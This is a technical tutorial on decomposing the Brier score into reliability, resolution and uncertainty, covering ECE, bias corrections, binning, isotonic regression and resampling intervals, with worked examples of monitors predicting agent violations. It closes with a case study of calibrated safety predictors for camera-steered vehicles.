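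Many recalibration methods never give two different predictions the same new value. These methods leave the groups intact, so resolution stays the same and any change in the Brier score is a change in reliability. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, use this to measure how much recalibration has helped by comparing the scores before and after, without having to estimate the calibration error.

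### The terms as differences between scores

Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that anyone can get the three terms by scoring three sets of predictions on the same outcomes:

- the issued forecast, with the probabilities that the forecaster stated
- the recalibrated forecast, with the frequency of each group
- the base-rate forecast, with r for every case.

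Reliability is the issued forecast's Brier score minus the recalibrated forecast's. Resolution is the base-rate forecast's score minus the recalibrated forecast's, and uncertainty is the base-rate forecast's score. For A, reliability is 0.0676 − 0.06696 = 0.00064, resolution is 0.09 − 0.06696 = 0.02304, and uncertainty is 0.09.

Reliability is how much the Brier score would have fallen if each group of predictions had been labelled with its observed frequency. Resolution is how much lower the relabelled predictions would have scored than a constant prediction of the base rate. Neither term can be negative, because for any grouping, the observed frequencies give the lowest possible Brier score.

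The three differences add up to the issued forecast's score under any scoring rule. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score has a decomposition of this kind, in which reliability and resolution are never negative. The logarithmic score's terms, for example, have different formulas from the Brier score's but the same interpretation.

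Siegert's version also makes explicit two choices that are implicit in Murphy's formulas. The first is the reference forecast. Siegert considers the base rate a poor reference when people could easily make a better forecast without the forecaster's help. Suppose the 1,000 runs match the earlier outdoor errand example, so anyone who knows which runs include the errand can forecast 0.18 or 0.02 and get a Brier score of 0.0836. Against this reference, A's resolution falls from 0.02304 to 0.01664, and reliability stays the same. Siegert found a larger effect for forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a score that extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. When he replaced the average over all years with a reference based on the previous summer, resolution fell by almost half.

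The other choice is the method of recalibration. Siegert turned the temperature forecasts into probabilities that a summer would be warmer than the one before, for the 27 summers from 1983 to 2009. The Brier score was 0.139. Replacing the predictions with the frequencies in five groups lowered it to 0.116, while fitting a smooth curve by logistic regression lowered it only to 0.128. Grouping therefore gave a reliability term of 0.022 and a resolution of 0.125, and logistic regression gave 0.010 and 0.113. Some of grouping's advantage probably comes from fitting chance patterns in the 27 outcomes. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* explains that the standard calculation tends to overestimate the reliability term when there are few predictions.

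### The Brier skill score

The Brier skill score is the fraction by which a forecaster improves on always predicting the base rate:

BSS = 1 − BS / [r(1 − r)] = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty.

The second form follows from Murphy's decomposition. It shows that forecasters beat the base rate only if their resolution is larger than their reliability term.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Score after recalibration | Brier skill score |
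|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00064 | 0.02304 | 0.06760 | 0.06696 | 24.9% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.09000 | 0.09000 | 0% |
| C | 0.01178 | 0.02304 | 0.07874 | 0.06696 | 12.5% |

C's overconfidence cancels about half of the advantage it gains from sorting. After recalibration, A and C would both have a skill score of 25.6%.

A skill score of 100% would require predicting every outcome with certainty, so a much lower score can still be excellent. In Hoessly's osteoporosis simulation, stating the true risks improved the Brier score by a median of 0.011, which is a skill score of about 17%. The skill score also depends on the reference forecast, and a weak reference makes it higher. Against a reference forecaster who knows about the outdoor errands, A's skill score is 19% and C's is only 6%.

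Unlike the Brier score, the skill score can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Its formula usually uses the base rate observed in the same cases, so the divisor changes with the outcomes. The effect is extreme with two runs. If both are safe or both are unsafe, the divisor is zero and the skill score is undefined. If exactly one is unsafe, the observed base rate is 0.5. A forecaster who believes that each run has a 10% chance of a violation would then get a skill score of −64% for reporting 0.1 twice, but 0% for reporting 0.5 twice. Because the skill score exists only in this case, a forecaster who cares only about that score does better to report 0.5.

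Murphy found that this incentive weakens as the number of forecasts grows. A skill score calculated over the whole collection is approximately strictly proper when there are at least 100 forecasts. Taking the base rate from earlier data removes the incentive, because the divisor is then fixed before the forecaster makes any prediction.

### Resolution ignores direction

The resolution term measures how much the frequency of violations differs between groups, but not whether the groups with higher predictions have more violations. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) illustrates this with a forecaster who is always exactly wrong.

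On the 1,000 runs, this forecaster says 0 before each of the 100 violations and 1 before each of the 900 safe runs. The frequencies in the two groups are 1 and 0, so resolution is

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09,

the highest value possible. The penalty is in the reliability term, which is 1 because every prediction is as far as possible from the frequency that followed it. The Brier score is 1 − 0.09 + 0.09 = 1, the worst possible.

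Giving this forecaster the maximum score for resolution makes some sense, because anyone who knew about the reversal could recalibrate the predictions by inverting them and would then know every outcome in advance. But a high resolution term alone doesn't show that an operator can safely use the predictions as they are.

Prati and Johari also describe a version of the decomposition that accounts for whether risk rises with the prediction. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the best correction to the predictions that never reverses their order. For the forecaster who is always wrong, this correction replaces every prediction with 0.1, so resolution is 0 and the reliability term is 0.91. The method assumes that a higher prediction should mean a higher risk, and where this is false it understates how much information the predictions contain.

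### Predictions that rarely repeat

A, B and C use a few round numbers, but a computer may produce a different probability for every run. Each group then contains a single run, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1. As Prati and Johari note, this makes reliability equal to the whole Brier score and resolution equal to uncertainty, whatever the predictions are. The decomposition still holds, but it adds no information about the forecaster beyond the Brier score.

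The usual solution is to put similar predictions into bins, such as all those between 0 and 0.2, and to compare each bin's average prediction with its frequency. This hides differences within each bin. Suppose forecaster D predicts 0.08 for 500 runs, 100 of which turn out unsafe, and 0.12 for the other 500, which are all safe. Grouping by the exact predictions gives a reliability term of 0.0144, a resolution of 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.0944. But in a single bin from 0 to 0.2, the average prediction and the frequency are both 0.10, so reliability and resolution are both zero, as they are for B.

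The three terms now add up to 0.09 instead of 0.0944. Stephenson and colleagues show that such a gap always equals the variance of the predictions within the bins minus twice the covariance between predictions and outcomes within the bins. For D, the variance is 0.0004. Twice the covariance is −0.004, which is negative because the higher prediction went to the safer runs. The gap is therefore 0.0004 + 0.004 = 0.0044.

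In their own example, Stephenson and colleagues used 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than usual. The Brier score was 0.19. With all the forecasts in one bin, reliability and resolution were zero and uncertainty was 0.25, so the three terms summed to more than the Brier score, whereas D's summed to less. The sum was too high because, within the bin, the forecast probabilities tended to be higher for warm cases than for cool ones. The gap shrank as the number of bins increased.

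Stephenson and colleagues add the extra terms to resolution, arguing that recalibration can't easily remove them, while Siegert's score differences include them in reliability. Published values of reliability and resolution may therefore differ even for the same predictions and bins.

### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning researchers often report the expected calibration error (ECE) instead of the reliability term. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives the formula for yes-or-no outcomes. In the notation used here, it is

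ECE = Σ w_k |f_k − p̄_k|,

where p̄_k is the average prediction in bin k, f_k is the frequency of the event in that bin, and w_k is the bin's share of the cases. ECE is thus the average absolute gap between prediction and frequency. Squaring the gaps instead turns it into the reliability term for the same bins, a connection that *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) makes in a more general form.

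With one bin for each prediction, A's ECE is

0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.016.

C's ECE is 0.071 and B's is 0, the best possible value. ECE ranks B first, A second and C last, while the Brier score puts A first and B last. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) uses a forecaster like B to warn that a large ECE is always bad but a zero ECE is not necessarily good. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* criticises the widespread use of ECE as a stand-in for the quality of predicted probabilities. A developer who selected monitors by ECE alone would choose B's, which would be no help in deciding which runs to stop.

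#### Why the Brier score is never below ECE squared

The proof twice uses the fact that the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The difference between them is a variance, which cannot be negative.

Within bin k, the average of p − y is p̄_k − f_k. Its square is therefore no larger than the average of (p − y)² in that bin. Taking the weighted average over all bins gives

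Σ w_k(p̄_k − f_k)² ≤ BS.

ECE is itself a weighted average, of the absolute gaps |p̄_k − f_k|. Its square is therefore no larger than the weighted average of the squared gaps:

ECE² ≤ Σ w_k(p̄_k − f_k)².

Together, these give ECE² ≤ BS for any choice of bins. For C, the three quantities are about 0.0050, 0.0118 and 0.0787. For the forecaster who is always exactly wrong, all three are 1.

The inequality means that a low Brier score limits how large the ECE can be, but the limit is loose. A's score of 0.0676 guarantees only that its ECE is at most 0.26, while its actual ECE is 0.016. A low ECE does not guarantee a low Brier score, since B has an ECE of zero and a worse Brier score than A or C.

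Gruber and Buettner prove a similar result for classifiers with any number of classes. They show that the square root of the Brier score is at least as large as several stricter measures of calibration error, which are in turn at least as large as the ECE. They also show that the ECE and most other common measures can be zero for a model that is far from calibrated.

#### How ECE can miss miscalibration

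Binning can hide errors from ECE, as it can from the reliability term. D's ECE is 0.12 with separate groups for 0.08 and 0.12, but 0 with a single bin. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that binning can never increase ECE, so a small ECE for binned predictions doesn't show that the original predictions are calibrated. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* notes that one very wrong prediction may barely affect ECE, because ECE compares only averages.

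Another problem is that many papers calculate ECE only for the class to which a model gives the highest probability, comparing that probability with how often the class is correct. If a monitor gives a violation a probability of 0.1, this counts as 0.9 confidence in "safe" and goes into the same bin as a prediction of "unsafe" with 0.9 confidence.

Suppose a monitor assigns a 0.1 probability of a violation to 100 runs, of which 20 turn out unsafe, and 0.9 to another 100, which all turn out unsafe. Its confidence in the more likely label, safe or unsafe, is 0.9 for every run. That label is correct for 80 of the first 100 runs and all of the second 100, or 90% overall, so the expected calibration error (ECE) calculated from this confidence is zero. But violations were twice as common as predicted in the first group. ECE calculated from the probability of a violation is 0.1, because the prediction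 in each group is 10 percentage points too low.

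## Estimating the three terms from few predictions

Forecaster A's reliability term came from comparing three predictions with the frequencies of violations in 800, 150 and 50 runs. Those frequencies depend partly on chance. If the household agent did another 50 runs like the ones A rated at 0.60, it would probably not commit exactly 35 violations again. The reliability term squares the gap between prediction and frequency, so chance gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling, and with few predictions they can make up much of the term.

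### Why calibrated forecasters get a positive reliability term

Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and each of the n_k runs in group k independently has probability q_k of a violation. The observed frequency f_k then has a variance of q_k(1 − q_k)/n_k, which is also the expected squared gap between the prediction and the frequency. The group's weight in the reliability term is n_k/n. Multiplying the two cancels n_k, so each group adds q_k(1 − q_k)/n on average, however many runs it contains. The total is

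expected excess = (1/n) × Σ q_k(1 − q_k).

With 200 predictions in 10 groups and an average q(1 − q) of 0.09, the excess is 10 × 0.09 / 200 = 0.0045. A forecaster with no calibration error would therefore get a reliability term of 0.0045 on average, seven times A's 0.00064. The excess is proportional to the number of groups and inversely proportional to the number of predictions. For a miscalibrated forecaster, the same excess is added to the real calibration error.

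Random variation also spreads out the groups' frequencies, which affects the resolution term. If r is the long-run base rate, the expected error in resolution is [Σ q_k(1 − q_k) − r(1 − r)]/n, which is usually positive but can be negative. The uncertainty term is too low by r(1 − r)/n on average. The three errors cancel when the terms are combined, so the Brier score has no such bias.

The excess makes recalibration look more useful than it is. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) shows that the usual calculation overstates how good a score a forecaster could reach after recalibration. In the example with 200 runs, replacing the predictions with the observed frequencies seems to improve the score by 0.0045. On new runs, the same replacement would worsen the score by about that much, because the original predictions were already right.

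### The Ferro-Fricker correction

Nobody knows the q_k, so the excess has to come from the data. The correction that Christopher Ferro and Thomas Fricker proposed in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* estimates each q_k(1 − q_k) in the same way as Lai and colleagues estimate the floor. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives formulas that reduce to two quantities:

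- c = (1/n) × Σ n_k f_k(1 − f_k)/(n_k − 1), summed over groups with at least two cases
- u = r(1 − r)/(n − 1), where r is now the observed base rate.

The corrected terms are

- reliability − c
- resolution − c + u
- uncertainty + u.

Subtracting c removes the estimated effect of chance from both reliability and resolution. In reliability, chance creates gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and in resolution it spreads the observed frequencies apart. Adding u corrects for the observed base rate being slightly closer to the data than the true base rate is. Both c and u cancel when the three terms are combined, so the corrected terms still give the same Brier score.

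The table applies the correction to one group of 20 runs with a prediction of 0.10, out of 200 runs in all.

| Violations in the group | Frequency | Contribution to reliability | Correction | Corrected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00100 | 0 | 0.00100 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00047 | −0.00047 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.00025 | 0.00067 | −0.00042 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.00100 | 0.00084 | 0.00016 |

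If the true probability is 0.10, the corrected contributions average zero over all possible outcomes, while the uncorrected ones average 0.00045. The correction doesn't make any single result accurate. With two violations, for example, the observed frequency equals the prediction, but the corrected contribution is negative. Such negative values offset the positive ones that occur when chance produces a large gap between prediction and frequency.

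For forecaster A's 1,000 runs, c is 0.00043 and u is 0.00009. The correction lowers reliability from 0.00064 to 0.00021, so chance alone would produce about two-thirds of the original value. Resolution barely changes, from 0.0230 to 0.0227.

The correction matters much more for the 27 forecasts of European summer temperatures that Siegert divided into five groups of 4 to 8, where c is 0.032. The reliability term falls from 0.022 to −0.010, so these forecasts give no evidence of miscalibration. The corrected uncertainty term is 0.2507, which is above the maximum possible value of r(1 − r), 0.25. Siegert suggests shrinking all the corrections by the same factor, just enough to keep every term within its possible range. Here the factor is 0.70, which gives a reliability of 0, a resolution of 0.109 and an uncertainty of 0.248. These values are easier to report, but when averaging results over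 many small samples it is better to keep the negative estimates, because removing them brings back some of the bias.

Ferro and Fricker also proved that no decomposition can be completely unbiased. In a group with a single case, an estimate can take only two values, one for a violation and one for a safe run, so its expected value is linear in q. The quantity to subtract, q(1 − q), is quadratic, so no estimate can match it on average for every q. The correction skips these groups and leaves their excess in place. This hardly matters when 200 predictions are spread evenly over 10 groups, but if every prediction is different, the correction leaves reliability unchanged.

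Siegert tested the correction on 100 simulated sets of 250 forecasts. The event's probability was 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55, and the forecaster stated it correctly except that she said 1 instead of 0.55. Her true reliability term was 0.034. The standard estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average. The corrected estimate was too low by 0.0012 on average, which could easily be chance in 100 repetitions. Estimates from individual sets had a standard deviation of about 0.012, about four times the systematic error that the correction removed, so the corrected terms still need intervals.

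### When different predictions share a bin

Binning similar predictions avoids single-case groups, but it brings in the two within-bin terms that Stephenson and colleagues identified:

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + V − 2C.

Here V is the within-bin variance, (1/n) Σ (p_i − p̄_k)², and C is the within-bin covariance, (1/n) Σ (p_i − p̄_k)(y_i − f_k).

Suppose monitor E predicts 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 for 100 runs each, and the observed frequencies of violations are 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.30. Each predicted value is 5 percentage points away from the observed frequency. The table shows the terms with two bins (split at 0.2), three bins (split at 0.1 and 0.3) and a separate bin for each predicted value.

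| Bins | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | V | 2C | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.01000 | 0.16 | 0.00250 | 0 | 0.1525 |
| 3 | 0.00125 | 0.00500 | 0.16 | 0.00125 | 0.00500 | 0.1525 |
| 4 | 0.00250 | 0.01000 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.1525 |

With two bins, the errors cancel and E seems perfectly calibrated. Monitor F's predictions are all 3 percentage points too high, so its reliability term is 0.0009 however one bins them. E therefore looks better calibrated than F with two bins and worse with three or four.

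The "generalized resolution" of Stephenson and colleagues, which is resolution − V + 2C, depends less on the choice of bins than ordinary resolution does. For E it is 0.0075, 0.00875 and 0.01 under different binnings, while ordinary resolution halves when a third bin is added. The extra terms also measure how much the Brier score worsens if users see only the bin averages. If an operator sees E's predictions rounded to the averages of the three bins, the score rises from 0.1525 to 0.15625.

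Using more bins hides fewer errors but adds more noise. In E's 400 runs, chance would add about 0.0015 to the reliability term with four bins and 0.00075 with two. No number of bins is right for every sample, and a small change in the number can change the results a lot. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted observed frequencies against predictions for 86 forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger. The plots with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins looked drastically different, and the one with 10 had a sharp spike near a prediction of 0.25. A developer who tries several bin counts could report whichever gives the lowest reliability term.

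### Isotonic regression and the CORP method

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose choosing the bins from the data with isotonic regression, which fits an order-preserving step function. They call the method CORP, partly after the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm that computes the fit, where "violators" are values that are out of order. The algorithm sorts the runs by prediction and treats each outcome as its own block. Whenever a block has a higher frequency than the next one, the algorithm merges them and uses their combined frequency, until no block has a higher frequency than the next.

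Here is the result for eight invented runs.

| Prediction | Outcome | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

The violation at 0.10 comes before safe runs at 0.20 and 0.30, so the algorithm merges the three. It merges the runs at 0.50 and 0.60 for the same reason. Each flat step is a bin, and its height is the frequency of violations in that bin.

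Reliability and resolution are again differences between Brier scores. The Brier score is 0.195 for the original predictions, 0.146 for the fitted probabilities and 0.234 for the base rate of 3/8. Using unrounded scores, reliability is 0.195 − 0.146 ≈ 0.050 and resolution is 0.234 − 0.146 ≈ 0.089. Uncertainty is the base rate's score, 0.234. Dimitriadis and colleagues call reliability "miscalibration" and resolution "discrimination", and prove that both equal Murphy's terms when the groups' frequencies already rise with the predictions. CORP would therefore give forecasters A and C the same terms as before.

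No other rising step function has a lower Brier score on the same data, and the user has no settings to adjust. That makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis, but it doesn't prevent overfitting. In the example, the fit gives the last run a 100% chance of a violation based on one outcome, and the first two runs a 0% chance based on two. An operator who used this fit on new runs would rely on probabilities of 0% and 100% that eight runs can't support.

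The size of this problem is easiest to calculate for a forecaster whose predictions are all different and have nothing to do with the outcomes. The true resolution is zero, but the fit will find some rising pattern by chance. If every outcome has probability q, the average resolution it reports is

q(1 − q) × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n.

For 200 runs and a 10% hazard, this is 0.0022. Ten bins of 20 runs would give 0.0041, so isotonic regression overfits less than ten bins do here, even though it has no fixed limit on the number of steps.

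The rain forecasts for Niamey show how much this can matter. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four of them: a forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a statistically corrected version of it, a forecast based on past rainfall frequencies, and a logistic regression. The last column is the Brier score minus miscalibration.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Score after recalibration |
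|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| Corrected European Centre | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
| Past frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| Logistic regression | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.189 |

The European Centre's forecast scored worse than always predicting the base rate, which scored 0.244, even though its discrimination was better than that of two of its rivals. Its main fault seems to have been poor calibration. But at this base rate, even an uninformative forecaster who made 86 different predictions would get a discrimination of about 0.011 on average. The difference in discrimination between the European Centre's forecast and the corrected version is 0.014, only slightly more than that, so it is weak evidence that the correction lost information.

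In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, CORP estimated the event frequencies more accurately than 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins, or bins with equal numbers of forecasts, at every sample size tested. The simulated forecasts were calibrated, so the true frequency rose with the prediction, as CORP assumes. Even then, the average squared error for continuous predictions shrinks only in proportion to n to the power −2/3, where n is the number of cases, so making it 100 times smaller takes 1,000 times as many cases.

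#### Fitting on separate data

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, recommend fitting the recalibration on separate data. They also mention an alternative, cross-fitting, which splits the data into parts and fits the probabilities for each part using the other parts. With either method, a run's own outcome no longer affects its fitted probability.

This doesn't remove all of the bias. They estimate reliability as the average distance (squared distance, for the Brier score) between the predictions and the fitted probabilities, and noise in the fit makes that estimate too large. If one instead subtracts the recalibrated predictions' Brier score on new runs from the original predictions' score, the noise makes the difference too small, and for a calibrated forecaster the difference is negative on average. An operator deciding whether to use a particular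 recalibration should still look at that difference, because it shows whether the recalibrated predictions score better.

### Intervals for the terms

Resampling can show whether a reliability term is larger than chance would explain. The analyst keeps the predictions, draws an artificial outcome for each run using its predicted probability, calculates the reliability term, and repeats this 1,000 times. The 1,000 resulting values show what a calibrated forecaster with these predictions would get.

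For ten groups of 20 runs, each with a q(1 − q) of about 0.09, the artificial terms would average 0.0045 and exceed roughly 0.008 about 5% of the time. For A's predictions for 1,000 runs, the artificial terms would average 0.00045 with a standard deviation of 0.0004, so A's term of 0.00064 is consistent with perfect calibration. C's term of 0.01178 is far too large to be consistent with perfect calibration.

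Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same approach to draw consistency bands around the line where frequencies equal predictions. They also draw confidence bands around the fitted step function, simulating outcomes from the fitted probabilities instead of the original predictions. In their simulations, the 90% bands were generally accurate or slightly too wide.

To get an interval for resolution, one can repeatedly draw 1,000 runs with replacement from A's 1,000 and recalculate resolution for each resample. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% interval. If the method chooses bins or fits a step function, it must do so again in each resample. A's resolution of 0.023 has a standard error of about 0.005, which gives an interval from roughly 0.014 to 0.032. This is wide for 1,000 runs because most of A's resolution comes from the 50 runs with a prediction of 0.60. Resampling doesn't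 help if the data contain no violations, as often happens with very rare events, because no resample will contain any either.

The same interval is misleading for reliability. Each resample adds new chance gaps to those already in the data, so its reliability term is too high on average, and the term can never be negative. It is better to use the resamples only to measure the error of the corrected estimate. Each resample's error is its corrected reliability minus the original data's uncorrected reliability. If the middle 95% of these errors runs from −0.002 to 0.003, the interval runs from 0.003 below the original corrected estimate to 0.002 above it.

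Siegert derived formulas that give approximate standard errors for the three terms without resampling. In his simulations, error bars of two standard errors contained the true value in 91 to 97 of 100 trials. He also applied the formulas to ten years of daily forecasts of whether the temperature in Dresden would be more than 5°C above normal for the season. The corrected reliability term was 0.00041 with a standard error of 0.00045, so more than 3,000 forecasts were too few to tell whether the forecasts were miscalibrated.

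When two forecasters predict the same runs, each resample should contain the same runs for both, since a run that is hard for one is often hard for the other. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) used a linear approximation of the recalibration to develop tests for whether two forecasters differ in calibration or discrimination. In surveys of expected inflation, they found that forecasts could differ significantly in discrimination even when their overall scores did not.

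### Runs that share a cause

These calculations all assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the 200 runs took place in 20 kitchens, ten in each, and that all ten runs in a kitchen end the same way because the distance to the porch determines whether the agent gets back in time. A group of 20 runs from two kitchens then contains only two independent outcomes. For a 10% hazard, the variance of the group's frequency is 0.09/2 = 0.045 instead of 0.09/20 = 0.0045.

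With ten such groups, a calibrated forecaster's reliability term would average 0.045, ten times the earlier figure. The Ferro-Fricker correction would remove only about 0.0024 of this, because it treats the 20 runs in a group as independent. Resampling individual runs would also give intervals that are much too narrow, which can be fixed by drawing 20 kitchens with replacement and keeping all ten runs from each one. Even if outcomes within a kitchen have a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as for independent runs when all ten runs get the same prediction.

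The 4,928 Pacific forecasts that Stephenson and colleagues used came from 56 places on 88 dates. Neighbouring places tend to be warm or cool together, so there were far fewer than 4,928 independent outcomes. Resampling should draw whole dates, each with all 56 places. Because warm spells in the Pacific can last for several seasons, drawing blocks of consecutive dates would be better still.

Runs of an AI agent may share a starting scenario, an attack text or a model version, and whoever does the resampling has to know which of these affect the outcomes. With only three scenarios, resampling whole scenarios will give a very rough interval, and more runs of the same three won't improve it much. Resampling also can't reveal an error that affects every run, such as a judge model that always labels a certain kind of violation as safe.

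## Predicting whether a camera-controlled vehicle will stay safe

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict the safety of three machines that neural networks steer from camera images. The first is a simulated racing car, and it is safe while it is on the track. The second is a simulated "cart pole", a cart that moves back and forth to keep a pole upright, and it is safe while the pole leans less than 6 degrees. The third is the Donkey Car, a physical car on a two-lane track, and it is safe while it is in the right-hand lane. They code a safe outcome as 1, so their predicted probabilities are chances of being safe.

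### Why safety becomes a chance event

In a simulation without noise, the car's exact position, speed and direction determine where it will be 60 frames later, because the controller always responds to the same image in the same way. Someone who knew all of this could predict the outcome with certainty, but the predictor receives only the most recent images and steering commands. One image shows where the car is but not its speed. A series of images shows its approximate speed, but many slightly different states would still look the same.

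Mao and colleagues therefore treat the true state as a random draw from the states that fit the images. If the car would still be on the track in 80% of those draws, the chance of safety is 80%. This probability is conditional on the images, so a longer series of them could change it. Random disturbances to the car or camera also add to the uncertainty.

The prediction concerns whether the car is safe at a single moment. A car that leaves the track after 30 frames and is back on it by frame 60 counts as safe at a horizon of 60 frames, although an operator would probably want to know that it left.

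*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) takes a different approach for a robot arm that learns tasks such as plugging in a USB connector. It codes a violation as 1 and estimates the risk of one at any later time, giving less weight to later violations. With a discount of 1% per step, a violation certain to happen in 50 steps gets a value of only 0.61. This discounted value works for deciding when a backup controller should take over, but it is not the probability of a yes-or-no event, so a Brier score would penalise the correct value as an underestimate.

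### From images to probabilities

Mao and colleagues distinguish a "safety label predictor", which outputs "safe" or "unsafe", from a "safety chance predictor", which outputs a number between 0 and 1. They turn a label predictor into a chance predictor by using the output of the network's last layer, which assigns each label a number so that the two add up to 1. These numbers often match the observed frequencies poorly, so they then recalibrate them.

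The eight networks compared are of two kinds. A monolithic predictor predicts future safety directly from past images. A composite predictor first forecasts future camera images, usually in a compressed form, and a separate evaluator then classifies the forecast as safe or unsafe. Most of the networks are either LSTMs, which read a sequence one step at a time, or Transformers, which compare all of its steps with each other. The "VQ-Transformer" is a composite predictor that compresses each image into entries from a learned codebook.

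The data for each machine are split at random into four sets:

- training data, for fitting the networks
- calibration data, for tuning them and fitting the recalibration
- validation data, for calculating error bounds
- test data, for the final scores.

The racing car has 240,000 training cases and 60,000 in each of the other sets, and the cart pole has 90,000 in each.

If several cases come from the same drive, a random split can put frames recorded a moment apart in both the training and the test data. Mao and colleagues state that every case comes from an independent trajectory. This is easy to arrange in a simulator but harder to imagine for the Donkey Car, for which they labelled more than 10,000 images by hand.

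### Bounding an error nobody can observe

Mao and colleagues say they aim to produce an interval that contains the true chance of safety given the images. Because nobody can observe that chance, they replace it with the share of safe outcomes in a bin of similar predictions. They then apply conformal prediction, which uses a set of past errors to set a limit on the next one.

For the racing car, they sort the validation cases by predicted probability and cut them into 10 bins of equal size, or 6,000 cases each. An earlier version of the study, by Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, gives the remaining settings. The procedure for each bin is:

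1. Draw 1,000 cases from the bin with replacement.
2. Calculate their average prediction and the share that were safe, and record the gap between the two.
3. Repeat this 200 times and rank the gaps.
4. Use the 191st smallest gap as the bin's error bound.

If someone drew one more sample the same way, its gap would be equally likely to take any of the 201 possible ranks. The chance that it falls within the bound is therefore at least 191/201, or just over 95%.

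This guarantee covers the average of a new sample from the same bin, not individual situations. Suppose every case in a bin gets a prediction of 0.90, but the chance of safety is 0.99 for half of them and 0.81 for the other half. The average gap is zero and the bound will be small, but every prediction is off by 0.09. Mao and colleagues say that the interval around a prediction contains the true probability of safety in 95% of cases, but their theorem supports this only for bin averages.

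A small bound also doesn't mean that the predictions are useful, since always predicting the base rate would give small bounds too. Even a calibrated predictor's bounds reflect chance variation, which is larger in smaller samples. In a calibrated bin where 90% of cases are safe, the bound is about 0.019 with samples of 1,000 and about 0.059 with samples of 100, the size the 2023 version used for the cart pole.

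| System | Share of test errors within the bounds | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 96.24% ± 4.75% | 0.0924 ± 0.0438 |
| Cart pole | 96.09% ± 5.71% | 0.0409 ± 0.0200 |
| Donkey Car | 98.52% ± 3.76% | 0.0628 ± 0.0296 |

The bounds held slightly more often than the guaranteed 95%. The average bound for the racing car was 0.0924, but the bounds differed widely between types of predictor. The 2023 version reports the same figure as the mean over six predictors and ten horizons. In that version, the average bound is 0.016 for the four monolithic predictors and 0.245 for the two composite ones. A bound of 0.245 turns a prediction of 0.70 into an interval from about 0.46 to 0.95, which would rarely be narrow enough to decide whether to stop the car.

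The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the validation data. Mao and colleagues expect an unfamiliar trajectory to get a less certain prediction and therefore a wider interval. The procedure doesn't ensure this, because each bin's bound is fixed in advance. A prediction of 0.98 in an unfamiliar scene gets the same bound as any other prediction in the top bin.

A separate remedy deals with distorted forecast images. The evaluator predicts the probability of safety for several altered copies of an image, and a small update to the network then pushes the average probability towards 0 or 1. On strongly distorted racing-car images, this lowered the share of unsafe scenes labelled safe from 53% to 7%. These figures measure only the labels, which the update could improve while making the probabilities overconfident.

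### What recalibration changed

Mao and colleagues report the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score for every network at three horizons per machine. The table shows averages over the eight networks at the longest horizon.

| System and horizon | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 180 | 0.196 | 0.015 | 0.268 | 0.148 |
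| Cart pole, 30 | 0.388 | 0.029 | 0.317 | 0.101 |
| Donkey Car, 90 | 0.254 | 0.121 | 0.176 | 0.130 |

Recalibration lowered the ECE in 71 of the 72 combinations of network, machine and horizon, and the Brier score also in 71. It helped the Donkey Car least.

Recalibrated predictors with similarly low ECEs can have very different Brier scores. For the racing car at a horizon of 60, the composite LSTM has an ECE of 0.0002 and a Brier score of 0.1666, while the VQ-Transformer has an ECE of 0.0008 and a Brier score of 0.0600. The LSTM is slightly better by ECE, but its Brier score is almost three times as high.

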